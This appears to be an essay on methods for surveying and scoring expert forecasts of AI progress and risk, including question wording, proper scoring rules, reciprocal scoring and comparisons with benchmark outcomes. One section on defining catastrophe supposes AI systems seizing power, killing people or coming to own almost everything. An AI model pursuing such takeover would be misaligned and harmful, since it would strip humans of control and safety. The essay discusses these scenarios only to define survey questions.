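In every round of AI Impacts' survey, respondents have given later dates for automating all occupations than for automating all tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016 they gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance within 45 years and the full automation of labour a 50% chance within 122 years, a gap of 77 years. The gap grew to 104 years in 2022, then shrank to the 56 years that Portfolio reports for the latest round.

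Grace and colleagues suggest several explanations:

- They told respondents to assume no major disruption to science only when asking about tasks.
- Before asking about all occupations, they asked about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then asked respondents to name an occupation that machines would take over late. Thinking about hard cases may have pushed the dates back.
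- Respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".
- They may have forecast when firms would adopt the machines, despite the instruction to ignore adoption.

AI Impacts could test the first two explanations by giving half of the respondents a version with the extra sentence, or without the preliminary questions. Until someone does this, we can't tell which date better reflects what AI researchers think. The 10% dates in 2023 were only ten years apart (2027 and 2037), so most of the effect is on the later part of the forecast.

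When asked in 2023 which occupations would become automatable late, the respondents named computer and mathematical jobs more often than any other category. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, expects AI to take over programming early and then speed up everything else. If many AI researchers still hold the view they gave in 2023, the order in which jobs become automatable is a good subject for a comparison.

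The form of the answer also had a large effect. Grace and colleagues gave half of their respondents fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked for the year in which the chance would reach each one. They gave the other half fixed years and asked for the probabilities. The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away with fixed probabilities and 34 with fixed years. If organisers used fixed probabilities for the safety community and fixed years for typical experts, they could find a 17-year gap between two groups with identical beliefs. They should use one form for everyone, or assign both forms at random within each group.

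Grace and colleagues didn't know which form of the question was more accurate, so they weighted both equally. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement, so two analysts could get different headline dates from the same answers.

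### Letting a panel decide

No measurement could settle some important questions, such as how fast AI is progressing in general. Organisers can settle these through intersubjective resolution, in which they name a panel in advance and resolve the question by what its members later say.

For its first wave, FRI wrote three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant but rarely produces original scientific ideas. In the rapid one, it writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and independently develops cures for cancer. The moderate scenario falls between the two. FRI then asked panelists "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality.

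The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. FRI first published these figures as chances, and people still often quote them that way, but they are predicted shares of a vote. The blogger titotal explained the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025), which separates three questions:

- What is the chance that progress will be rapid?
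- What is the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

FRI asked for a share of the panel, but in a footnote it described the question as asking for the chance that an option would be the panel's most common choice, and in the main text it presented the answers as the chance of rapid progress.

The three answers can differ even if everyone reasons perfectly. In titotal's example, someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance and thinks the panel would pick "rapid" with 90% probability if progress were rapid and 20% if it weren't. The chance that the panel picks "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

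The share follows a similar formula. Let *p* be the chance of rapid progress, *a* the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid, and *b* the share who would choose it otherwise. If FRI scores answers by their squared error, as titotal reports, the best answer is the expected share:

expected share = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

An answer of 23% doesn't determine *p*, which would be about 19% if *a* is 80% and *b* is 10%, but about 33% if *a* is 70% and *b* is zero. The share is guaranteed to equal *p* only when the whole panel is certain to recognise what happened (*a* = 100%, *b* = 0), in which case a panel is hardly needed.

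Many panelists probably didn't do this calculation. The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages, and one superforecaster later said he had misread it. FRI had already excluded another question, about students' use of AI, because so many people misunderstood it. Nobody can now tell which of the three questions each panelist answered.

By 2 December 2025 FRI had corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, defended the method on the grounds that FRI needs questions it can score and people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. He also argued that a stubborn panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still usefully forecast what the others will say. He thought the error did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, each of which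 was supported by several pieces of evidence. The critic accepted this, but noted that only a handful of the 18 questions dealt with AI progress in general, so this question mattered more than most.

Asking forecasters to predict what share of a panel will choose an answer can also make two groups appear to disagree less than they do. Suppose a safety researcher gives rapid progress a 70% chance and an economist gives it 10%, and both expect 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 15% otherwise. Their best forecasts of the share are 60.5% and 21.5%, so a 60-point disagreement about rapid progress becomes a 39-point gap. The gap shrinks further if the safety researcher also thinks that typical experts are slow to recognise rapid progress.

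To fix this, titotal proposes asking several questions. Panelists would first give their own probability for each scenario, which nobody can score. They would then estimate the chance that each scenario will be the panel's most common choice, and the share of panelists who will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid. Researchers could score the answers about the panel and use the direct answers to see what people believe. LEAP's later AGI question is an improvement because it asks for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, which is a yes-or-no event. But that probability still combines a forecast of AI with a forecast of the panel.

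### Complaints about the scenarios

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard makes a separate criticism, that even the slow scenario requires a lot of progress. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours and can write songs as good as a major label's. Household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. The panelists had no option for stagnation or "none of these".

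Bouchard thinks the list may have anchored panelists, leading them to treat the slow scenario as the least that could happen. Metaculus forecasters expect a reliable general household robot in mid-2032, though their question has stricter criteria than FRI's scenario.

One of the report's authors replied that panelists only had to choose the best-matching scenario, so anyone who expected less progress than the "slow" scenario described could still choose it. Some panelists had complained that AI had already reached the slow scenario. FRI had also tested versions with a section on current capabilities, but longer surveys tire people and make their answers worse.

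The reply explains how to read the votes, but it doesn't show that anchoring was absent. To test for anchoring, FRI would have to give a random half of the panel a different set of scenarios. The "slow" category also groups people who expect stagnation with people who expect useful household robots, a distinction that matters when testing the gradual view. The first release of the report by Murphy and colleagues added to the confusion by describing the slow scenario as a plateau with few improvements on current AI. A fourth scenario with almost no progress would have avoided much of this confusion.

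### What counts as a catastrophe

Questions about catastrophe are harder still. In its 2024 study of people who disagreed about AI risk, FRI defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or unrecoverable collapse. Collapse meant world output below $1 trillion a year, about 1% of its 2022 level, or a world population below one million. Either condition had to begin before 2100 and last at least a million years.

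Rosenberg later explained that FRI had wanted something closer to the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. After several interviews, his team still had no satisfactory criteria for that or for a permanent dystopia. Its advisers from the worried side thought extinction and collapse would cover enough.

In an online exchange with Rosenberg, one reader estimated that this definition covered only about a quarter of the existential risk from AI. AI systems might seize power and kill hundreds of millions of people, yet leave many alive in a booming economy. They might also gain legal rights, outcompete people and end up owning almost everything without killing anyone. The reader acknowledged that people might disagree about how bad the peaceful outcomes would be.

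FRI had tried to cover some of this with a question about AI displacing humans, but its wording also included cases in which people willingly deferred to AI advisers. The exchange produced a better candidate, under which an AI takeover has happened if AI systems have so much control that they could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. The reader added that these systems must either have taken over without being humanity's intended successors, or have turned out badly misaligned with the people who chose them. Rosenberg thought this was a promising direction.

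The rewording captures what many safety researchers fear, but two people with the same evidence could disagree about what AI systems could "easily" do. A panel would have to decide, and its members might not be free to answer honestly if they lived under AI control. FRI's original definition can't produce a useful score either, since nobody could confirm a million-year collapse. Both versions can be used to measure what people believe, but not how accurate their forecasts are.

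Other surveys set very different thresholds. An MIT-led study of 272 experts, announced in June 2026 in GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI*, counted more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm as catastrophic. FRI's spring 2026 question required the deaths of at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg: Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article. That is around 800 times the MIT study's threshold for deaths.

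| Survey | What counts | Does a takeover without mass death count? |
|---|---|---|
| FRI's 2024 study | Extinction or a million-year collapse | No |
| FRI, spring 2026 | Deaths of at least 10% of humanity | No |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | Yes, if severe and permanent |
| MIT-led study, 2026 | Over one million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | Possibly, as comparable harm |

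The relative gap between the two groups' forecasts depends heavily on how the catastrophe is defined. In its 2024 study, FRI asked participants for the probability of existential catastrophe and also for the probability that more than 60% of humans would die within five years. The worried group's median was 20% for existential catastrophe and 32% for the mass-death question, while the sceptics' medians were 0.12% and 1%. The worried group's median was therefore about 170 times the sceptics' on the first question and 32 times on the second.

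### Benchmarks that change or run out

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, may not avoid these disputes, even though they produce a number. A benchmark can change or become too easy before the question's deadline.

LEAP's panelists forecast the best AI score in 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. FRI treated a score of 90% on the first three difficulty levels as saturation. In June 2026 Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, published a corrected version after finding errors in 42% of all the problems. The corrected version has 43 problems at the hardest level, down from 50.

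Only some errors cause correct answers to be marked wrong. But if more than 10% of a test's official answers are wrong, a system that solves every problem correctly will score below 90%, and a question about saturation will wrongly resolve to "no". Switching to the corrected set solves this, but the outcome then depends on problems the forecasters may not have had in mind. The organisers should state before the survey which version will count if the benchmark changes.

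METR's time horizons have a different weakness. METR estimates how an AI model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, so it needs tasks long enough for the best models to fail. In May 2026 it warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so they can't settle a question about a one-month horizon, however capable the models become. A change of method can also change which of two close forecasts is right. A correction in March 2026 cut the values for recent models by up to 20%, and a 20% cut would turn a reading of 3.5 hours into 2.8.

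The longest recorded time horizon also changed while LEAP's panelists were answering. When the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) opened its survey on 20 April, the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours, and FRI asked how long it would be by the end of 2026. On 8 May, METR added a model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Panelists who answered in the survey's last three days could have seen this result, while earlier respondents had to predict it. FRI could have closed the question as soon as METR published, or analysed the late answers separately.

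For questions that run to 2030, the organisers can name a replacement benchmark in advance or name the people who will choose one. Letting a panel choose brings back some of the problems of intersubjective resolution, but the panel would only have to agree on a suitable test, not on how much AI had progressed.

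## Eliciting honest probabilities and scoring them

A well-written question is of little use if forecasters gain by reporting something other than what they believe. A safety researcher might overstate a risk to draw attention to it, and an economist might understate it to avoid looking foolish. Organisers can discourage this by paying or ranking forecasters with a proper scoring rule, which gives them the best expected score when they report what they believe.

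### Scoring a yes-or-no forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If someone believes the probability is *p* but reports *q*, their expected score is:

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first term on the right depends only on what the person believes. The second is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only if *q* equals *p*. Someone who believes the probability is 30% expects a score of 0.21 if they report 30%, 0.25 if they report 50%, and 0.30 if they report 0%.

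Other reasonable-looking formulas lack this property. If organisers scored people by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of its square, the same person would expect a score of 0.42 for saying 30% and 0.30 for saying 0%. Forecasters would do best by rounding every belief to 0% or 100%.

The logarithmic score is also proper. If a forecaster gives an event probability *q*, the penalty is −ln(*q*) if the event occurs and −ln(1 − *q*) if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is 30% expects a penalty of 0.61 if they report 30% and 0.69 if they report 50%. The logarithmic score differs from the Brier score mainly in penalizing confident mistakes more heavily. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but the logarithmic penalty for an event that happens is 4.6 after a forecast of 1%, 6.9 after 0.1%, and infinite after zero.

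Most of the tournaments behind today's forecasting research used Brier scores. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) describes one in which experts forecast 166 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2013. The experts knew the organisers would score them this way, which gave them a reason to report their true beliefs.

A badly designed prize can reward dishonest forecasts. Suppose 100 forecasters all believe that each of ten independent events has a 70% chance, and only the best score wins money. If everyone reports 70%, they all tie, and each has a 1% chance of winning a random draw. If one forecaster instead says 100% every time, they will beat the rest whenever at least nine of the events happen, a chance of about 15%. Organisers can avoid this by paying everyone in proportion to their score.

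Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Even a perfect forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.25 on a coin toss and 0.09 on an event with a 90% chance, so the two groups' scores are comparable only if they answered the same questions at about the same time. Researchers often adjust for difficulty by comparing each forecast with other people's. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) subtracted each individual's Brier score from that of the median of the previous 11 forecasters on the same question. If the median was 60%, the individual said 80% and the event happened, the result is 0.16 − 0.04, or 0.12 in the individual's favour. The public forecasting site GJ Open also ranks people by how much more accurate they are than the crowd, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*.

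### Scoring dates and quantities

Many AI questions ask for a number, such as a benchmark score, and forecasters answer with percentiles. A proper way to score these is the quantile loss, also called pinball loss. For a percentile *τ*, written as a fraction, a forecast *q* and an outcome *y*, the loss is:

- *τ* × (*y* − *q*) if the outcome is above the forecast
- (1 − *τ*) × (*q* − *y*) if it is below

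Suppose someone's 90th percentile for the longest METR time horizon at the end of next year is 100 hours. The loss is 0.9 × 50 = 45 if the result is 150 hours, but only 0.1 × 50 = 5 if it is 50 hours. Each hour above the forecast adds nine times as much loss as each hour below it, so the forecaster minimizes their expected loss by giving the number they think the outcome has a 10% chance of exceeding, which is their true 90th percentile. For the median, hours above and below the forecast add the same loss.

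Squared error is unsuitable for scoring percentile forecasts, including those of AI timelines, because it rewards people for hiding their uncertainty. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) used it for one of two accuracy measures in an experiment on forecasting methods. The paper illustrates the calculation with a forecast of New York's temperature that has 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees. If the temperature turns out to be 75, the squared errors add up to 1,125, where lower is better. Someone who answered 80 for all five percentiles would score only 125. Under the quantile loss, where lower is also better, the original forecast scores 9.5 and the five identical answers score 12.5.

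### Reciprocal scoring

No scoring rule helps if a question resolves after forecasters have stopped caring about the payment. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, described this problem in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). FRI set money aside to pay accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for the XPT's short-run questions, but a promise of $10 for being right about 2100 would have motivated nobody.

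Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock had proposed reciprocal scoring for such cases. In this form of intersubjective resolution, organisers divide skilled forecasters into separate groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median. The organisers can pay as soon as everyone has answered.

The argument for honesty is that each forecaster expects the others to look for the truth. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any research, and none would gain by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always researches the question thoroughly, and expect thorough research to lead everyone to the same number, they can win only by doing the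 research too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the accurate answer a Schelling point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it.

To test the method, Karger and colleagues recruited members of the public online in June 2021 and asked them to forecast ten outcomes for the end of that month, including Covid cases, the oil price and the weather. After exclusions, 1,284 participants remained. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. They told one group that they would score its forecasts against the real outcomes, and another that they would score its forecasts against superforecasters' answers. The third, a control group, knew that its prizes would go to people drawn at random.

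| Group | People | Median error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 |
| Scored against superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 |
| Not scored | 433 | −0.34 |
| Superforecasters, scored against outcomes | 17 | −0.87 |

The errors are in standard deviations, with the control group's average set to zero. Reciprocal scoring did about as well as ordinary scoring, and both beat no scoring. On the measure that used all five percentiles, ordinary scoring did slightly better. The experiment is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder. But the questions were about the following few weeks, there was plenty of public data, and people had little reason to expect superforecasters to be badly wrong.

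Karger and colleagues then tried the method on a question whose answer can't be checked. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated how many lives each of 13 policies would save from Covid in the US. The teams worked separately, and their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. They also forecast total deaths, which can be checked. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, but just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 it was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Two independent teams can therefore agree closely and both be badly wrong, although the error in total deaths doesn't prove that the policy rankings were wrong.

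### Why it may reward conformity

Reciprocal scoring gives forecasters a reason to hide a belief that they don't expect the other group to share. In the model that Karger and colleagues use, forecasters care partly about the truth and partly about matching others. If *T* is a forecaster's own best estimate, *M* the answer they expect from others, and *α* and *π* the weights they give to truth and to the prize, their best answer is:

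(*α* × *T* + *π* × *M*) / (*α* + *π*)

The model assumes that everyone's evidence is equally unbiased. Under that assumption, each person expects the others to agree with them on average, *T* equals *M*, and the honest answer is the best one. When the safety community and typical experts disagree, neither side accepts the assumption.

Suppose a safety researcher gives an event a 70% chance, an economist gives it 10%, and each knows what the other's group thinks. If the organisers score each on how closely they match the other's group, and both care about the truth as much as the prize, both will say 40% and the disagreement will disappear from the data. If they care nine times as much about the prize, the safety researcher will say 16% and the economist 64%. Scoring people against their own group would avoid this reversal, but it would discourage a safety researcher with private doubts from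 reporting them.

After the Covid tournament, 7 of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey told Karger and colleagues that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though on average they estimated the difference at only 15%.

Private information creates a similar problem. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams, because if each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding some fact, there is a 0.5% chance that the whole team will miss it (0.9⁵⁰). This works for an obscure news article but not for confidential results at an AI company. An employee can safely assume that outsiders haven't seen those results, and so has a reason to ignore them. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers in advance, so Karger and colleagues recommend keeping the teams anonymous.

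It also matters whether forecasters are asked for their own beliefs or for predictions of other people's. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that someone asked to predict a random New Yorker's view on a complex topic might just say 50%. In the XPT, FRI asked forecasters for their own beliefs, with no reward for accuracy, and then asked them to predict what superforecasters and experts would say. Its report relied mainly on forecasters' own beliefs.

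A comparison of the two groups could do the same. Everyone would state their own probability and then predict both groups' medians, with payment only for the predictions. The predictions would show whether each group understands the other. Karger and colleagues mention a related proposal by Scoblic and co-authors, who identified four schools of thought on China and argued that the best forecasters would be able to predict what each school would say.

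### Small probabilities

Forecasts of catastrophe often involve very small probabilities, which scores give forecasters little incentive to report accurately. Someone who believes an event has a 1% chance but says 0.1% worsens their expected Brier score by (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081. If a tournament paid $1,000 per point, this would cost them about eight cents. Misreporting 30% as 50% would cost $40, around 500 times as much.

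The logarithmic score is stricter. A forecaster who believes 1% but says 0.1% adds 0.014 to their expected penalty, about a sixth of what they would add by saying 50% when they believe 30%. But almost all of that deterrent comes from the rare cases in which the event happens. If 100 independent events each have a 1% chance, there is a 37% chance that none of them will occur, and someone who said 0.1% for each will then score better under either rule than someone who said 1%. For human extinction the incentive fails altogether, because the organisers can pay out only if it hasn't happened, so a forecaster who cared only about money would say zero.

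Without useful incentives, the way organisers ask a question can change the answers enormously. FRI surveyed 912 college graduates alongside the XPT and asked them for the probability of human extinction by 2100. Their median was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. FRI then asked the same sample again in a different format. It first showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and then asked them to fill in the blank in "1-in-X".

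| Event by 2100 | Median answer as a percentage | Median answer as 1 in X, after examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million |

The median estimate of the risk from AI fell by a factor of 600,000 in the new version, which changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so the result can't show how much each change contributed. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when FRI later removed the lowest examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have been badly calibrated, or may have just wanted to say that the risk was very low.

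Neither set of answers is very reliable. People who rarely deal with probabilities below 1% may write "2%" to mean "unlikely". Karger recalled that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about the risk of human extinction from AI but put it at about 15%. The examples may correct this habit or bias people towards very small numbers.

Examples can also raise estimates. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million, then changed her answer to one in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. The correct figure is around one in 50,000. One person's guess proves little, but researchers can use questions with known answers, like this one, to find out which format works best. Karger said in 2024 that Pavel Atanasov was leading such an experiment,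 and that in early results from a few hundred people, some formats produced more accurate answers than others.

At the time of the interview, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) hadn't tried the two formats on experts or superforecasters. An employee commenting personally on FRI's announcement of the XPT results expected the format to matter less for these groups, because most of the experts already had views on the topic and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still change forecasts by a factor of 600. Until someone runs the test, the absolute level of any group's extinction forecast is very uncertain. The difference between two groups is more reliable if both saw the same format, though one group could be more sensitive to the format.

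### Panels, tournaments and markets

Organisers can pay selected people for their forecasts, run a contest with prizes for accuracy, or let people bet against each other in a prediction market. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, and the price of a contract serves as the forecast.

| Method | Long-run questions | Conditional forecasts | Shared reasoning |
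|---|---|---|---|
| Paid panel | Organisers get answers but can't reward accuracy in time | Experts can consider any policy, including one nobody will adopt | Organisers can pay for written explanations |
| Tournament | Prizes work for questions that resolve within a few years | Organisers can score an answer only if the condition occurs | Rivals gain by keeping good arguments to themselves, unless they work in teams |
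| Prediction market | Traders must tie up money until the question resolves | Traders get their money back if the condition doesn't occur | Traders profit from information that others lack |

The cost of tying up money can distort a market's long-run prices. Suppose a contract pays $1 in 14 years and traders could earn 5% a year elsewhere. A dollar in 14 years is worth about 50 cents today, so someone who gives the event a 60% chance will pay only 30 cents. The distortion is even greater for low probabilities. If the contract costs 10 cents, a trader who is certain the event won't happen can bet 90 cents against it to collect $1, but would earn far more by investing the 90 cents elsewhere. Nobody has a good reason to correct the price unless the market pays interest on deposits.

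Governments often want to know what effect a policy would have, but a forecast of what will happen if the policy is adopted can mislead them. Karger and colleagues give the example of a mask mandate. If governments impose mandates mainly when an epidemic is severe, a forecaster should expect more deaths in scenarios with a mandate, even if masks save lives.

Suppose a severe epidemic and a mild one are equally likely. The severe one kills 400,000 people without a mandate and 300,000 with one, while the mild one kills 200,000 without a mandate and 150,000 with one. If governments impose a mandate in 90% of severe epidemics and 10% of mild ones, the correct forecast is 285,000 deaths given a mandate and 220,000 given none. The mandate cuts deaths by a quarter in both epidemics, but a reader who treated the difference between the two forecasts as its effect would conclude that it causes 65,000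 deaths. Similarly, forecasters might expect more AI disasters in worlds with strict AI laws because disasters lead to strict laws.

Karger and colleagues avoid this by asking forecasters to assume that the government adopts the policy immediately and that everything else stays the same. Nobody can check the answer, because the government usually won't adopt the policy immediately. A market therefore can't settle such a question, but a panel can answer it, with or without reciprocal scoring. Rosenberg argues for paid panels partly for this reason. He also notes that policymakers want forecasts from recognised experts, most of whom don't use forecasting sites.

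Panel members may not try very hard. In the 2021 experiment, people who knew that nobody would score their answers were less accurate. The XPT recruited experts and offered prizes, but it ran for months, and many more experts than superforecasters dropped out. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that some of the online debates were excellent while others resembled two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. He would now ask fewer questions, and FRI moved towards shorter surveys after the XPT.

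A paid panel that also competes for accuracy bonuses on questions resolving within a year or two is probably the best way to compare the safety community with typical experts. The panel's long-run answers would still depend on the forecasters' honesty, but the short-run results would show how accurate the same people are when their forecasts are scored.

### The missing models

A policymaker can't learn from a probability alone why the forecaster chose it. In *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting*, dschwarz, FutureSearch and colleagues (2024) argue that forecasters' reasons and models are often more valuable than their final numbers, and that forecasting platforms throw most of this value away. They quote the economist Tyler Cowen, who had asked people predicting disaster from AI for peer-reviewed models instead of "vertically stacked arguments". They found more stacked arguments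 in FRI's 2024 study of people who disagreed about AI risk. They were also promoting their own forecasting system, FutureSearch, which puts reasons and models first, but their criticism holds without it.

Explicit models have a clear advantage when two groups disagree, because anyone can change one assumption in a model like the AI Futures Project's and see how much the forecast date changes. A panelist who answers only "2050" gives critics no assumptions to test. But people still have to estimate a model's inputs, and building one takes far more work than most panelists will do for dozens of questions.

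Written rationales are an easier substitute, and there is now good evidence that they contain useful information. Karvetski and colleagues studied 55,463 rationales from a geopolitical forecasting tournament held from 2011 to 2015. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, check each one for 60 patterns of reasoning, such as using past data to estimate a probability or oversimplifying a complex situation. They combined the results into a single quality score.

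The quality score correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of individual forecasts and at 0.51 with the accuracy of forecasters over a season, accounting for about 4% and 26% of the variation. One rationale is therefore weak evidence of whether a forecast is right, but a person's rationales over many questions are fairly good evidence of their skill. The scores were better at identifying weak forecasters than the very best ones. The previous year's accuracy was a better guide to a forecaster's skill than the scores were.

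On the part of the data that people had also rated, human ratings predicted the accuracy of individual forecasts less well than the model's scores did, with correlations of 0.07 and 0.23. People rated longer rationales higher, although length had almost no relation to accuracy. In a newer set of forecasts, made after the model's training data ended, human ratings were about as good as the model's scores for judging individual forecasts but still worse for judging forecasters.

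Scoring rationales is an attractive way to compare the two groups because it doesn't require a track record, which few safety researchers or economists have. But the method may favor one group. Several of the patterns concern the use of statistics and past cases, while "inside view", roughly reasoning from the details of the case at hand, is listed as a bias. Someone who argues that AI will break with historical trends might lose marks for making that argument, even though it is the point in dispute. The evidence for the method also comes mostly from geopolitical questions that stayed open for weeks or months. People who knew the 60 patterns could also write rationales to match them.

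*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) suggests testing how well forecasters can predict which explanations other forecasters will find insightful. This would reward forecasters for understanding what others find convincing, but an explanation that convinces only one group would still need a separate rating from each group.

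## Forecasts of AI capabilities compared with what happened

Enough questions about AI have resolved since 2021 to compare several groups' forecasts with the outcomes. Most forecasters underestimated how well AI systems would score on tests. But *AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred, and forecasters of every background overestimated how well beginners using AI would do in a biology laboratory.

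### Mathematics tests and the XPT

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, asked professional forecasters to predict the best AI scores on two tests, MATH (competition mathematics problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects). According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the forecasters predicted a score of 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, and many of them considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* quotes Steinhardt as saying that the actual performance was in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions".

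Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023 were much better. The best MATH score that year, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so he had slightly overestimated progress. The best MMLU score, 86.4%, fell at the 66th percentile, so he had slightly underestimated progress on that benchmark. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that machine learning researchers in general had become better calibrated by then, while superforecasters still expected too little progress. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did. Because the two accounts conflict, the contests are poor evidence about which group was better.

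The XPT put the same questions to superforecasters and experts in 2022, and 38 of the 172 had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred. One of the benchmarks, QuALITY, tests how well a model understands long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
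|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each outcome between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But rapid improvement in language models drove all four, and counting them as a single surprise would favour the experts by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

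The experts may also have done better for a reason that had little to do with AI. Specialists may expect more from new technology than generalists do, which makes their forecasts more accurate when progress is fast and less accurate when it is slow. Experts on climate technology expected more progress in their own field than superforecasters did, and they were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

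Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions in the XPT. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Most of these questions were unrelated to language models, so there could still be a real difference in accuracy on AI. Many of the experts had ties to effective altruism, so their lead on the AI questions doesn't show that typical experts would also have beaten the superforecasters.

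Individual forecasters in both groups were far more accurate than educated members of the public, but less accurate than two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. These methods did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that even these medians were more accurate than extending the current trend.

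Other XPT questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### LEAP's near-term questions

LEAP's experts are closer to the people governments consult, and their early forecasts of test scores have also been too low. One question concerned LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of problems from programming contests. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced the collection, reported that the best model without external tools solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones.

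In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists to predict the best score that AI would reach on the hard problems. The institute's report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, gives the median expert's predictions as 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the 2030 prediction about five years early. Because the question counts the best score, it can no longer resolve below 33%.

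The forecast error looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader of FRI's report pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost 7 percentage points. The median expert had in effect predicted that AI would solve two problems in 2026, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had solved one problem each, three different problems in all, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the number solved by at least one model.

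Luck may also have contributed to the result. A model with a 20% chance of solving each of 15 problems would solve five or more about one time in six. The question counts only the best result by any model on any version of the test, which favors lucky results. A good forecaster should have allowed for this, but it still makes the result weaker evidence of a leap in ability than the jump from 14% to 33% suggests.

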